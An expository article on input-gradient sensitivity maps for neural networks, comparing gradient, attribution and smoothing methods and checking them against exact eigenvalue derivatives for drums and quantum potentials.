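# Sensitivity maps: using input gradients to compare what neural networks depend on

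## Background: input gradients, eigenvalues and encodings

A sensitivity map shows how strongly one output of a trained neural network changes when each number in its input changes slightly. For a network that classifies photographs, the map has the same layout as the photograph, and a bright pixel marks a place where a slight change would greatly shift an output, for example the score for "dog". Researchers use these maps to find out what a network depends on and whether two networks depend on the same things.

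Maps of image classifiers are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map of a dog would look like. For this reason, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) judged their results by eye in *SmoothGrad*, a paper on reducing the visual noise in these maps. Maps are easier to check for networks that predict eigenvalues, the numbers that determine the tones of a drum or the energy levels of a particle, because a formula gives the correct derivative to compare them with.

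### The input gradient

A trained network is a fixed function that maps an array of numbers to one or more output numbers. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one output with respect to each input number, at one given input. Each partial derivative is the slope of the output as one input number changes and the others are held fixed.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂² equals 7 at the input (1, 2). Its slope is 3 along x₁ and 2x₂ along x₂, so the gradient there is (3, 4). Raising x₂ from 2 to 2.01 increases f by 0.0401, close to the 0.04 predicted from the slope. At the input (1, 3) the gradient is (3, 6), and at (1, 0) it is (3, 0). The entry for x₁ stays the same because f is linear in x₁, while the entry for x₂ changes with the input. In a real network, the entries for most input variables change too, so a sensitivity map describes one input and may look quite different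 for the next. The prediction is also less accurate for larger changes. Raising x₂ from 2 to 4 adds 12 to f, but the slope at 2 gives a prediction of 8.

A network with several outputs has one input gradient for each output. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Software computes them by backpropagation, as in training, but takes derivatives with respect to the input while holding the weights fixed.

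The use of gradients to explain single predictions goes back to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010. Their "explanation vector" for a binary classifier is the gradient of the predicted class probability at a given data point. They tested it on Gaussian-process, nearest-neighbour and support-vector classifiers. In one test, the model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. When they ranked the substructures by mean gradient, nine of the ten already known to be toxic came near the top, and the five known to be detoxifying had a mean rank of 138. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to deep image classifiers. They treated a class score as roughly linear near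 a given image, took its derivative with respect to every pixel, and arranged the magnitudes in the same layout as the pixels. Sensitivity analysis had already been used in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*).

### Sensitivity, attribution and removal

"Sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" often refer to the same pictures, and Smilkov and colleagues use the first term for all of them. Using one term is convenient, but it obscures the three different questions people use the pictures to answer. The first is how the output responds to a small change in the input, which is called sensitivity and is measured directly by the input gradient. The second is how to divide the credit for the output among the parts of the input, which is called attribution. The third is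 what would happen if some part of the input changed a great deal or disappeared. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two with a car detector, where sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less a car and attribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the credit each input number gets relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of everything, such as an all-black image. The paper's method, integrated gradients, averages each partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the corresponding input number. For f at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the slope along x₁ is 3 throughout, and the slope along x₂ rises from 0 to 6, averaging 3. The attributions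 are 1 × 3 = 3 and 3 × 3 = 9, which sum to 12, the difference between f(1, 3) and f(0, 0). The components of the input gradient at (1, 3), which are 3 and 6, need not sum to this difference.

Removal methods alter the input and run the network again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a class of these methods, which differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effect. A shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), lists 26 of them, including the popular SHAP and LIME. The crudest version sets one input number to zero and records how far the output drops. The table shows the results of this and the other two calculations for f and for two further functions that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss.

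| Function and input | Input gradient | Shares by integrated gradients, baseline zero | Drop in output when each number alone becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂² at (1, 2) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 3x₁ + x₂² at (1, 3) | (3, 6) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agreement at (1, 2) is a coincidence. For the minimum of 1 and 3, only small changes to the smaller number affect the output, but setting either number to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two drops sum to 2. Attribution methods also disagree with each other on this example. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a rival rule from the economics of cost sharing that gives each number a share of one half, and they concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

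The function in the last row rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if x fell to 0. Zero is the correct answer to the question about small changes, but Sundararajan and colleagues count it as a defect of gradients, and for attribution it surely is one. Zero is also correct for small changes in a case that Baehrens and colleagues raise. At a point in the middle of a cluster, where the class probability peaks, the gradient is zero even in the one coordinate that separates the classes.

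Some authors use different categories; for example, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) classifies the response to infinitesimal changes as "local" attribution. Whatever the label, the derivative of a true eigenvalue is a fair reference for judging an input gradient but a poor one for judging shares of credit, which depend on the baseline as well as the function.

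### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a non-zero vector v that the multiplication only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that Av = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A matrix is symmetric if the entry in row i, column j always equals the entry in row j, column i. For example, the symmetric matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, because it takes (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A symmetric matrix with n rows always has n real eigenvalues, counting repeats, and a set of n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, one for each eigenvalue. The ordered list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

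A drum is a familiar example. Its membrane, held still at the rim, can vibrate in certain pure patterns, each with its own tone. These patterns correspond to eigenvectors (strictly, they are eigenfunctions, since they assign a height to every point of the membrane), and each tone's frequency is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. The Laplace operator takes the place of the matrix, and standard methods approximate it on a grid by a large symmetric matrix. *Neural networks for spectral optimization* (De Villeroché, Bogosel and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict the first ten eigenvalues of a drum from its shape. The paper cites the result, conjectured by Lord Rayleigh in 1877 and proved by Faber and Krahn in 1923, that the round drum has the lowest fundamental tone of all drums of equal area. Doubling a drum's width and length divides every eigenvalue by four, while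 moving or turning the drum changes none of them.

Energy levels in quantum mechanics are also eigenvalues. Ogure (2022), in *Observing how deep neural networks understand physics through the energy spectrum*, considers a particle moving along a line between walls at −1 and 1. A potential assigns an energy to each position, and only certain total energies are possible. Sampling the potential at evenly spaced points turns the Schrödinger equation into an eigenvalue problem for a symmetric matrix with the sampled values on its diagonal. The eigenvalues are the energy levels, and the squared entries of each eigenvector are the probabilities of finding the particle at the various points. If the potential is zero between the walls, the lowest levels in Ogure's units are about 1.23, 4.93 and 11.10. Changing the potential at one point changes one diagonal entry of the matrix, and a short formula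 gives the resulting shift of every level.

### Eigenvalues as outputs and as inputs

Ogure's network takes the sampled potential as input and returns the ten lowest energy levels, so at every potential it has ten input gradients, each with one entry per sampled point. Plotted along the line between the walls, each gradient is a per-eigenvalue sensitivity map. It is useful to keep the ten maps separate because averaging them would hide differences between the levels. For example, with a zero potential, a particle in the lowest state is most likely to be at the centre, while a particle in the next state has no chance of being exactly there. A narrow bump in the middle would therefore raise the lowest level considerably and hardly affect the second.

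The same holds for drums. *Operator Inference for Elliptic Eigenvalue Problems* (2025) describes a convolutional network that predicts a drum's eigenvalues from an image, with low errors across the first twenty. Pixels inside the drum are 1 and pixels outside are 0. Because the input is an image, each eigenvalue's sensitivity map is also an image.

Zhao and Fogler (2022), in *Can A Neural Network Hear the Shape of A Drum?*, reverse the problem by training a network to take the first hundred eigenvalues of a polygon and return a picture of the polygon on a square grid. They tested it on random pentagons. The title alludes to a famous question, whether two flat drums with identical spectra must have identical shapes. The gradient of any one output pixel has a hundred entries, one per eigenvalue, so a sensitivity map could be drawn as a row of bars showing which eigenvalues affect that pixel.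 Such a map would need more cautious interpretation because the eigenvalues of a real drum cannot vary independently. Enlarging the drum lowers all hundred together, and changing one while holding the rest fixed may produce a spectrum that no drum has.

### Encodings, internal representations and equal accuracy

The word "representation" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. De Villeroché and colleagues use it for the form in which a shape enters the network, while Montavon and colleagues use "internal representations" for a network's inner workings. "Encoding" is a clearer word for the form of the input. The internal representation is then the numbers that the hidden layers compute from that input.

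One drum can have many encodings. De Villeroché and colleagues describe some of their drums by thirty Fourier coefficients of the outline. For others they use grids of values, which may hold any of the following:

- the indicator, which is 1 inside the drum and 0 outside;
- the signed distance, which gives each point's distance to the nearest edge, with a sign for inside or outside;
- the landscape function, which has the shape of a membrane sagging under an even load.

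The choice of encoding matters a great deal. Removing a single point from the middle of a disc greatly changes the distance function but leaves the spectrum the same. With the same basic architecture, the mean error over ten eigenvalues was 0.93% for the landscape encoding (which includes a smoothed indicator and a measure of the landscape's slope), 11.54% for the indicator alone, and 33.06% when signed distance replaced the landscape. The landscape may work better partly because computing it already requires solving an equation closely related to the eigenvalue problem.

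A network's error does not show what the network depends on. On the indicator encoding, the convolutional model of de Villeroché and colleagues had an error of 11.54%, and DeepONet, an architecture that combines one sub-network for the shape with another for positions in the plane, had an error of 11.57%. The two models might respond to the same stretches of the drum's edge or to quite different ones. The researchers did not compute sensitivity maps.

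Functions can make identical predictions on all the available data and still have different gradients. Suppose that x₁ equals x₂ in every training and test case. The functions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then give identical predictions, but their gradients are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and their predictions differ on any new case where x₁ and x₂ are unequal. Montavon and colleagues raise a practical version of this concern, that high measured accuracy may come from artifacts in the data. Slopes can also differ when outputs are nearly equal. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1.

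Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if two networks compute the same function, their input gradients are equal everywhere, however different their hidden layers are. Input gradients can therefore reveal a difference between two functions, but not a difference in internal representation that leaves the function unchanged.

Accurate derivatives matter when someone uses the network to design a shape. De Villeroché and colleagues started with an ellipse six times as long as it was wide and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that, according to the network's derivatives, lowered the first eigenvalue. The final ellipse had a length-to-width ratio of 1.02, which is almost a disc, the shape that has the lowest first eigenvalue for a given area by the Faber-Krahn theorem. A network with equally good predictions but inaccurate derivatives could have led them to a different shape.

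## How a sensitivity map is computed and displayed

Computing a sensitivity map takes one run of the network forwards and one backwards. The steps are the same for a photograph, a potential or a drum:

1. Fix the weights at their trained values, and switch off anything random that training used, such as dropout, which disables a random subset of units.
2. Choose one output number, for example the third eigenvalue.
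3. Run the network forward on the input of interest and store the values that each layer computes.
4. Propagate the derivative backwards from the chosen output to the input, one layer at a time, by the chain rule.
5. Arrange the resulting numbers in the input's layout, as a curve for a potential or an image for a drum.

The fourth step uses only two derivatives for each unit, as Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz explain in *NeuralSens* (2020), an article on a software package for sensitivity analysis. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The derivative of the sum with respect to one of the inputs is the weight on that input, and the derivative of the unit's output with respect to the sum is the slope of the activation function at that sum. Multiplying these derivatives along each path from a network input to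 the output, then adding the products for all the paths, gives the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input.

For example, a small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output y = 0.5h₁ + 4h₂. At the input (1, 2), the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.5. The backward pass starts with the derivatives of y with respect to the hidden units, which are 0.5 and 4. The first unit is active and has slope 1, while the second is inactive and has slope 0, so only the first contributes to the gradient. Multiplying its derivative, 0.5, by its weights, 2 and 1, gives the input gradient (1, 0.5). At (2, 1), both units are active and the gradient is (5, −3.5).

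One backward pass gives the derivative of one output with respect to every input value. Computing the Jacobian of a network with K eigenvalue outputs therefore takes K backward passes, one per row, or ten for Ogure's network. Estimating a single row by slightly changing one input value at a time would take an extra forward pass for each value, or 16,384 extra passes for an image of 128 × 128 pixels.

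Some researchers differentiate the training loss instead of an output. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Sondak and Protopapas (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor*, trained a network to predict turbulent stresses at every height in a channel of flowing fluid. They mapped the absolute derivative of the loss over the whole predicted profile. They also considered the loss at single heights, but found those maps too noisy to interpret. A map of the loss shows where changing the input would alter the accuracy of the prediction, which can differ from where it would alter the prediction itself. Their loss was the mean squared error, and the derivative of a squared error is twice the error times the derivative of the output, so a perfect prediction would give a blank map even though the output still depended on the input.

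### Signs and multiplication by the input

On a map for an energy level, a positive entry means that raising the potential at that point raises the predicted level, and a negative entry means that raising the potential lowers the level. Taking absolute values or squaring the entries discards the sign. Squaring also exaggerates the contrast, since an entry three times as large as its neighbour becomes nine times as large.

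Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, where a ball can produce negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. They considered the sign informative for handwritten digits that are always white. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, also found that the better choice depends on the task. Their maps did much better with signs when the task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse on two tests that only rank pixels by importance. The sign matters for eigenvalues because a map of absolute values would hide the mistake if a network's predicted level fell where the true level rises.

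Another option is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the product w₁x₁ is the first input's contribution to the total, so multiplying turns a sensitivity into an attribution. However, Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-white edge in a photograph can create an edge in the product even if the gradient has none, and that a pixel with value 0 never shows up. This is a serious drawback for a drum drawn as ones on a background of zeros, because the product is blank everywhere outside the drum, including just beyond the rim, where an extra pixel would enlarge the drum.

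### Units and grid spacing

A derivative has units, and changing them can reverse the ranking of the inputs. In one *NeuralSens* example, a network predicts daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and a working-day index, which compares the day's expected demand with a Wednesday's. The table uses invented slopes for such a network and assumes standard deviations of 8 °C for the temperature and 0.1, or 10 percentage points, for the index.

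| Quantity | Temperature | Working-day index | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, index as a fraction | 2 GWh per °C | 100 GWh per unit | Index |
| Derivative, index in percent | 2 GWh per °C | 1 GWh per point | Temperature |
| Derivative times standard deviation | 16 GWh | 10 GWh | Temperature |

The first two rows describe the same dependence, since a change of units is the simplest change of encoding. The last row is the same in either unit, but it measures something slightly different, which is how far the output moves for a typical change in each input. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs for this reason. With images, scaling all pixels by one common factor is safer than scaling each by its own. A pixel that lies inside every drum in the dataset has a standard deviation of zero, so a separate factor would make its entry zero whatever its derivative was.

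Grid spacing has a similar effect. Suppose the output is the average of a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. If the network receives the curve as 10 sampled values, each has a weight of one tenth in the average, so every entry of the gradient is 0.1. With 100 values every entry is 0.01, and the map looks ten times fainter even though the output depends on the curve in the same way. Dividing each entry by the length of its grid cell gives 1 in both cases. For an image, the divisor is the area of a pixel. Going from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 pixels over the same square divides the raw entries by about four.

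This division recovers what physicists call a functional derivative, the response to a change in a continuous curve or field. *Exchange and correlation as a functional of the local density of states*, a paper on calculating the energies of electrons, starts instead from functional derivatives, replaces them with ordinary partial derivatives on a mesh, and returns to the continuous limit at the end.

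### Colours

A few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest. If the brightest colour represents the largest derivative, the map may look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Capping makes the map readable, but the capped pixels all look alike, so numerical comparisons should use the uncapped values.

Several maps can each have their own colour range or share one. If the largest entries of two eigenvalue maps are 10 and 0.1, separate ranges make the maps look equally bright, while a shared range makes the second look empty. Separate ranges are better for comparing where the eigenvalues are sensitive, and a shared range is better for comparing how sensitive they are.

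For photographs that contain two objects, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map separately to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the difference from blue through grey to red. Multiplying either map by 100 beforehand would not have changed the picture. The scaling also moves the zero point of a signed map. If the entries run from −1 to 3, zero becomes 0.25. A signed map is easier to read with a neutral colour at zero and equal ranges on either side.

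### Summaries over many inputs

To summarise a whole dataset, *NeuralSens* computes the derivative s of one output with respect to one input variable at each of N data points, and reports three measures:

- the mean, (s₁ + … + s_N) / N;
- the standard deviation of the N values;
- the "mean squared sensitivity", √((s₁² + … + s_N²) / N), which despite its name is a root mean square.

Pizarroso and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data in which Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise. Each input came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a third input, X₃, had no effect. The derivative of X₁² is 2X₁, which is positive for half of the data and negative for the other half. In the trained network, the sensitivity to X₁ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. The mean alone would make X₁ look as irrelevant as X₃, although X₁ has the strongest effect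 of the three. The root mean square avoids this mistake because squared values are never negative and so cannot cancel. It was about 0.03 for X₃, compared with roughly 2 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂.

The standard deviation gives separate information about how much the slope varies. For X₂ it was near zero because the slope was close to −0.5 everywhere, as it must be for a linear effect. The researchers say they have no firm rule for how small it must be to call an effect linear. The cancellation also occurs in the Madrid data, where warmer weather raises electricity demand in summer because people use more air conditioning, and lowers it in winter because they use less heating.

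These measures work best when each input entry means the same thing in every example. The tenth sampled point of a potential between fixed walls is always at the same position. A given pixel, however, may be in the middle of one drum and on the rim of another, so averaging its sensitivity over drums combines values from different parts of the drum. *NeuralSens* can also average the measures over all outputs, which for an eigenvalue network would merge the sensitivity maps for each eigenvalue into one.

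### SmoothGrad

Raw maps of image classifiers are speckled. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues shifted a photograph gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to the eye, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. (Such jumps are common in networks with units of the max(0, ·) kind.) SmoothGrad replaces the map M(x) by an average over noisy copies of the input:

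M̂(x) = [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)] / n

Each ε is an array of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues state σ as a share of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. For their photograph classifier, 10% to 20% gave the best balance between a clean map and a recognisable object, though the best level varied between images. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Taking 50 samples for a network with ten eigenvalues requires 500 backward passes per input.

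SmoothGrad averages gradients over neighbouring inputs, which is different from blurring the finished picture across neighbouring pixels. With enough samples, the result is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. Noise with σ = 0.01 removes practically all of the slope added by a small ripple such as 0.001 × sin(1000x). However, the result is no longer the derivative at x. For example, the slope of x³ at zero is 0, but its smoothed slope there is 3σ².

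*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. Stated this generally, the claim is hard to reconcile with SmoothGrad's formula, which averages that gradient over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the variants NoiseGrad, which adds the noise to the weights instead, and FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad.

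*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of the data, where the network's gradient means little, and that this adds noise to almost every map. It reports that up to 12.62% of the copies fall outside the range. The problem is worse for a drum given as zeros and ones, because practically every noisy copy contains values other than zero and one.

It is also unclear how much of the speckle should be removed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (2014) gives a reason why some of it may be a real defect of the model. The paper studies a kernel model, which is simpler than a neural network, that predicts kinetic energy from the density of particles on a grid. The model's derivative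 was very noisy because the training data varied in only a few directions and so gave no information about the slope in the many others. Errors of this kind may be nearly the same at all points near an input, in which case averaging over those points will not remove them.

For networks that predict eigenvalues, it is sensible to compute both the raw map and the SmoothGrad map and compare each with the true derivative. For shape design, only the raw map matters, because SmoothGrad would hide errors that affect the result. Smilkov and colleagues also obtained cleaner maps by adding noise to the training images, but this produces a different network, so the cleaner map does not describe the original one.

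### Integrated gradients and FullGrad

Integrated gradients averages slopes along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so its shares depend on the function far from the input. In the small network above, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), both hidden units are inactive for the first quarter of the line. The average gradient is therefore three quarters of (1, 0.5). The shares sum to the output of 1.5, and each is 0.75, even though the plain gradient is twice as large for x₁ as for x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the ranking of the inputs changes with distance from the baseline. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The gradient is (3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), but the shares are (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second.

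FullGrad, the method that Srinivas and Fleuret propose, adds the contribution of the biases, the constants inside the units. At (1, 2) the small network's derivatives times its inputs give 1 + 1 = 2, and the missing −0.5 is the bias of −1 in the first unit times the derivative with respect to it, 0.5. For networks of such units, this sum always equals the output exactly. The FullGrad map summarizes the sum only approximately, because it takes absolute values, rescales each layer's contributions to between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. In a test on photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those that rival methods ranked lowest. However, the map depends on how the network computes its function. For x above −1, the functions x and max(0, x + 1) − 1 are identical and have the same input gradient,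 but only the second has biases, so their FullGrad maps can differ. A FullGrad map is therefore unsuitable for comparison with the derivative of a true eigenvalue.

### A worked example: dark matter in simulated galaxies

De los Rios, Petač and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the Dark Matter distribution in simulated galaxies with Deep Learning*, had to make most of these choices. Dark matter is invisible, so astronomers infer it from its gravity. The researchers took about 2,000 galaxies from a cosmological simulation, where the true distribution of dark matter is known, and made three artificial observations of each from random directions and distances. Each observation has 128 × 128 pixels and up to eight channels: images in five colour bands and three maps of the brightness and motion of hydrogen gas. The convolutional network has about 1.3 million weights and returns 20 numbers, each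 the base-10 logarithm of the dark-matter mass within a certain radius, from 1 to 100 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Because the outputs are logarithms, an entry of 0.01 on a raw map means roughly 2.3% more mass per unit increase in the pixel's value.

The researchers computed the maps from a version of the network with two input channels, one colour band and the velocity of the gas along the line of sight. Its typical error at radii near 7 kiloparsecs was about 0.2, or a factor of 1.6 in mass. Two channels and 20 outputs give 40 maps per observation, and the researchers displayed those for the masses within 6 and 48 kiloparsecs. They applied SmoothGrad because raw maps are often noisy and can change greatly after a tiny change in the input. They laid the smoothed maps over the input images in green, with darker green showing greater importance. They left out the colour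 scale because they were interested in qualitative features.

Both outputs were most sensitive to the centre of the galaxy. The green areas followed its irregular outline, and the empty parts of the image had no influence. The output for the mass within 48 kiloparsecs was noticeably more sensitive than the other to the galaxy's outskirts and to small satellite galaxies nearby. De los Rios and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the network relies on physically relevant features.

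The best part of that evidence is the difference between the maps for the two radii. Both maps come from the same network, image and smoothing, so a method that only traced the bright parts of the image would have produced the same map twice. Some similarity is unavoidable because the mass within 48 kiloparsecs includes the mass within 6. But without a colour scale, the reader cannot tell whether the predicted outer mass is more sensitive to the image overall or only over a wider area. The green shading also does not show whether a brighter satellite raises or lowers the predicted mass. The simulation provides the true masses but not their true derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the researchers could only judge the maps' accuracy by eye.

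## The exact sensitivity of an eigenvalue

The true derivative of an eigenvalue, unlike that of the galaxy masses, is given by a short formula that mainly uses the matching eigenvector. This derivative is the exact sensitivity, so a network's map is correct to the extent that it agrees with the derivative.

### The formula for a symmetric matrix

Let A be a symmetric matrix, λₖ its k-th eigenvalue counting from the lowest, and uₖ the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Suppose that λₖ is simple, meaning that no other eigenvalue equals it. If the entries of A change by tiny amounts, and dA is the matrix of those changes, the eigenvalue changes by

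dλₖ = uₖᵀ(dA)uₖ

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so uₖᵀuₖ is the sum of the squared entries of uₖ, which is 1. The derivation starts from the definition Auₖ = λₖuₖ, which holds both before and after the change. Applying the product rule to each side gives

(dA)uₖ + A(duₖ) = (dλₖ)uₖ + λₖ(duₖ)

Next, we multiply both sides from the left by uₖᵀ. Because A is symmetric, uₖᵀA equals λₖuₖᵀ, so the second term on the left becomes λₖuₖᵀ(duₖ). The last term on the right becomes the same expression, so the two cancel, leaving the formula.

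The eigenvector changes with the matrix, but this has no first-order effect on the eigenvalue. The lowest eigenvalue, for example, is the smallest value that uᵀAu can take among all vectors u of length 1, and u is the eigenvector at that minimum. Near a minimum, a small change in u hardly changes uᵀAu, so an error of 1% in the direction of the eigenvector changes uᵀAu by on the order of 0.01%. Higher eigenvectors are not minima, but uᵀAu is flat around them in the same way.

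Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, trace the subject back to Rayleigh in the nineteenth century. They call this kind of derivation nonrigorous because it assumes that the eigenvalue and eigenvector vary smoothly, and then prove that both do when the eigenvalue is simple. Their version also covers nonsymmetric matrices, which need a second, "left" eigenvector and whose eigenvalues can move much further than the matrix does. An eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by at most the size of dA, meaning the greatest length dA can give to a vector of length 1.

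The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 3) is a small example. If its first diagonal entry rises by 0.1, dA has a single non-zero entry, so uₖᵀ(dA)uₖ is 0.1 times the square of uₖ's first entry. An eigenvalue's sensitivities to the two diagonal entries are the squared entries of its unit eigenvector.

| | Lower eigenvalue | Upper eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.303 | 3.303 |
| Sensitivity to the first diagonal entry | 0.916 | 0.084 |
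| Sensitivity to the second diagonal entry | 0.084 | 0.916 |
| Predicted change when the first entry rises by 0.1 | 0.0916 | 0.0084 |
| Actual change | 0.0914 | 0.0086 |

The prediction differs slightly from the outcome because the eigenvector rotates, which has a second-order effect on the eigenvalue. Raising both off-diagonal 1s together changes an eigenvalue at a rate of twice the product of its eigenvector's two entries, which is −0.555 for the lower eigenvalue. Sensitivity is therefore guaranteed to be non-negative only for diagonal entries, where it is the square of an eigenvector entry.

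Greenbaum and colleagues recommend checking such formulas numerically by changing the matrix slightly and dividing the change in the eigenvalue by the size of the step. The error shrinks in proportion to the step. In the example, a step of 0.1 gives 0.9138 and a step of 0.01 gives 0.9158, against an exact value of 0.9160. But if the step is too small, rounding error dominates, and in the seven-digit arithmetic common in neural networks this happens at larger steps than in higher-precision arithmetic. Software can also differentiate an eigenvalue solver automatically, as Martinet and Ftouhi (2026) do for convex shapes in *Numerical Exploration of the Range of Shape Functionals Using Neural Networks*.

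### Energy levels in a potential

In Ogure's problem, each sampled value of the potential is one diagonal entry of the matrix H. The exact sensitivity of energy level k to the potential at a grid point is therefore the square of the k-th eigenvector's entry at that point. Ogure derives this by differentiating ψᵀHψ, where ψ is the unit eigenvector. The terms that contain the derivative of ψ add up to the energy times the derivative of ψᵀψ, which is zero because the length of ψ stays at 1.

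The continuous version replaces the sum over grid points with an integral. If the potential changes by a small function h(x), level k changes by

dEₖ = ∫ ψₖ(x)² h(x) dx

where the square of the eigenfunction ψₖ integrates to 1. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Second-order Fréchet Derivatives of Eigenvalues of Sturm-Liouville Problems in Potentials*, derive it for a general class of equations on an interval, and *Uniform local Lipschitz continuity of eigenvalues with respect to the potential* (2019) presents it as a special case of a theorem by Kong and Zettl. Neither requires the potential to be smooth, or even continuous, so the formula applies equally to the jagged potentials in some of Ogure's datasets.

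A correct sensitivity map of a single energy level is never negative, because its values are squares. Guo and colleagues conclude that every level rises when the potential rises. This also holds for large changes, because a large change is a series of small ones, none of which can lower a level.

When the potential is zero, the map for the lowest level is the square of its eigenfunction, cos²(πx/2), which has a single hump with its peak at the centre. The map for the second level has two humps, with peaks at −½ and ½ and a zero at the centre, and each higher level adds one more hump. By these maps, a bump of height 1 over the middle tenth of the interval, from −0.1 to 0.1, raises the lowest level by about 0.198 and the second by about 0.006, a ratio of roughly 30.

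For other potentials, counting zeros is more reliable than counting peaks. In one dimension, the k-th eigenfunction crosses zero k − 1 times between the walls, and Ogure counted these crossings to confirm that the computed levels were the ten lowest. The crossings divide the map into k sections, but a section can have more than one peak. If the potential has two equal wells with a barrier between them, the lowest level's map peaks in each well and dips at the barrier without reaching zero. On a grid, a zero may also fall between two points and appear only as a small value.

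Guo and colleagues also study the second derivative, which determines how far the first-order prediction can be trusted. They prove that it is never positive for the lowest level between fixed walls. The prediction can therefore overestimate the new level, as it does for the lower eigenvalue in the table, but never underestimate it. This isn't guaranteed for higher levels, and the upper eigenvalue in the table rose by more than predicted.

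### A drum with a fixed edge

The shape of a drum enters the problem through its edge. For this case the exact sensitivity is Hadamard's formula:

dλₖ = −∫ (∂uₖ/∂n)² (V·n) ds

The integral runs along the edge. Here uₖ is the k-th vibration pattern, scaled so that its square integrates to 1 over the drum, and ∂uₖ/∂n is its slope at right angles to the edge. V is the small displacement of each edge point and n is the outward direction, so V·n is how far the point moves outwards. Sliding points along the edge doesn't change the drum's shape, so it contributes nothing. Pushing any part of the edge outwards lowers the eigenvalue or leaves it unchanged, and the effect is largest where the slope is steepest.

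Dabrowski (2017), in *A localized boundary deformation which splits the spectrum of the Laplacian*, proves a more general formula that also covers free edges. In the general formula, the factor multiplying the outward movement is

|∇u|² − λu² + (∂u/∂n)(Hu − 2∂u/∂n)

where ∇u is the full slope and H the curvature of the edge. On a fixed edge u is zero, so the terms with λ and H vanish. The membrane has no slope along the edge either, so |∇u|² is just (∂u/∂n)². Subtracting 2(∂u/∂n)² leaves −(∂u/∂n)².

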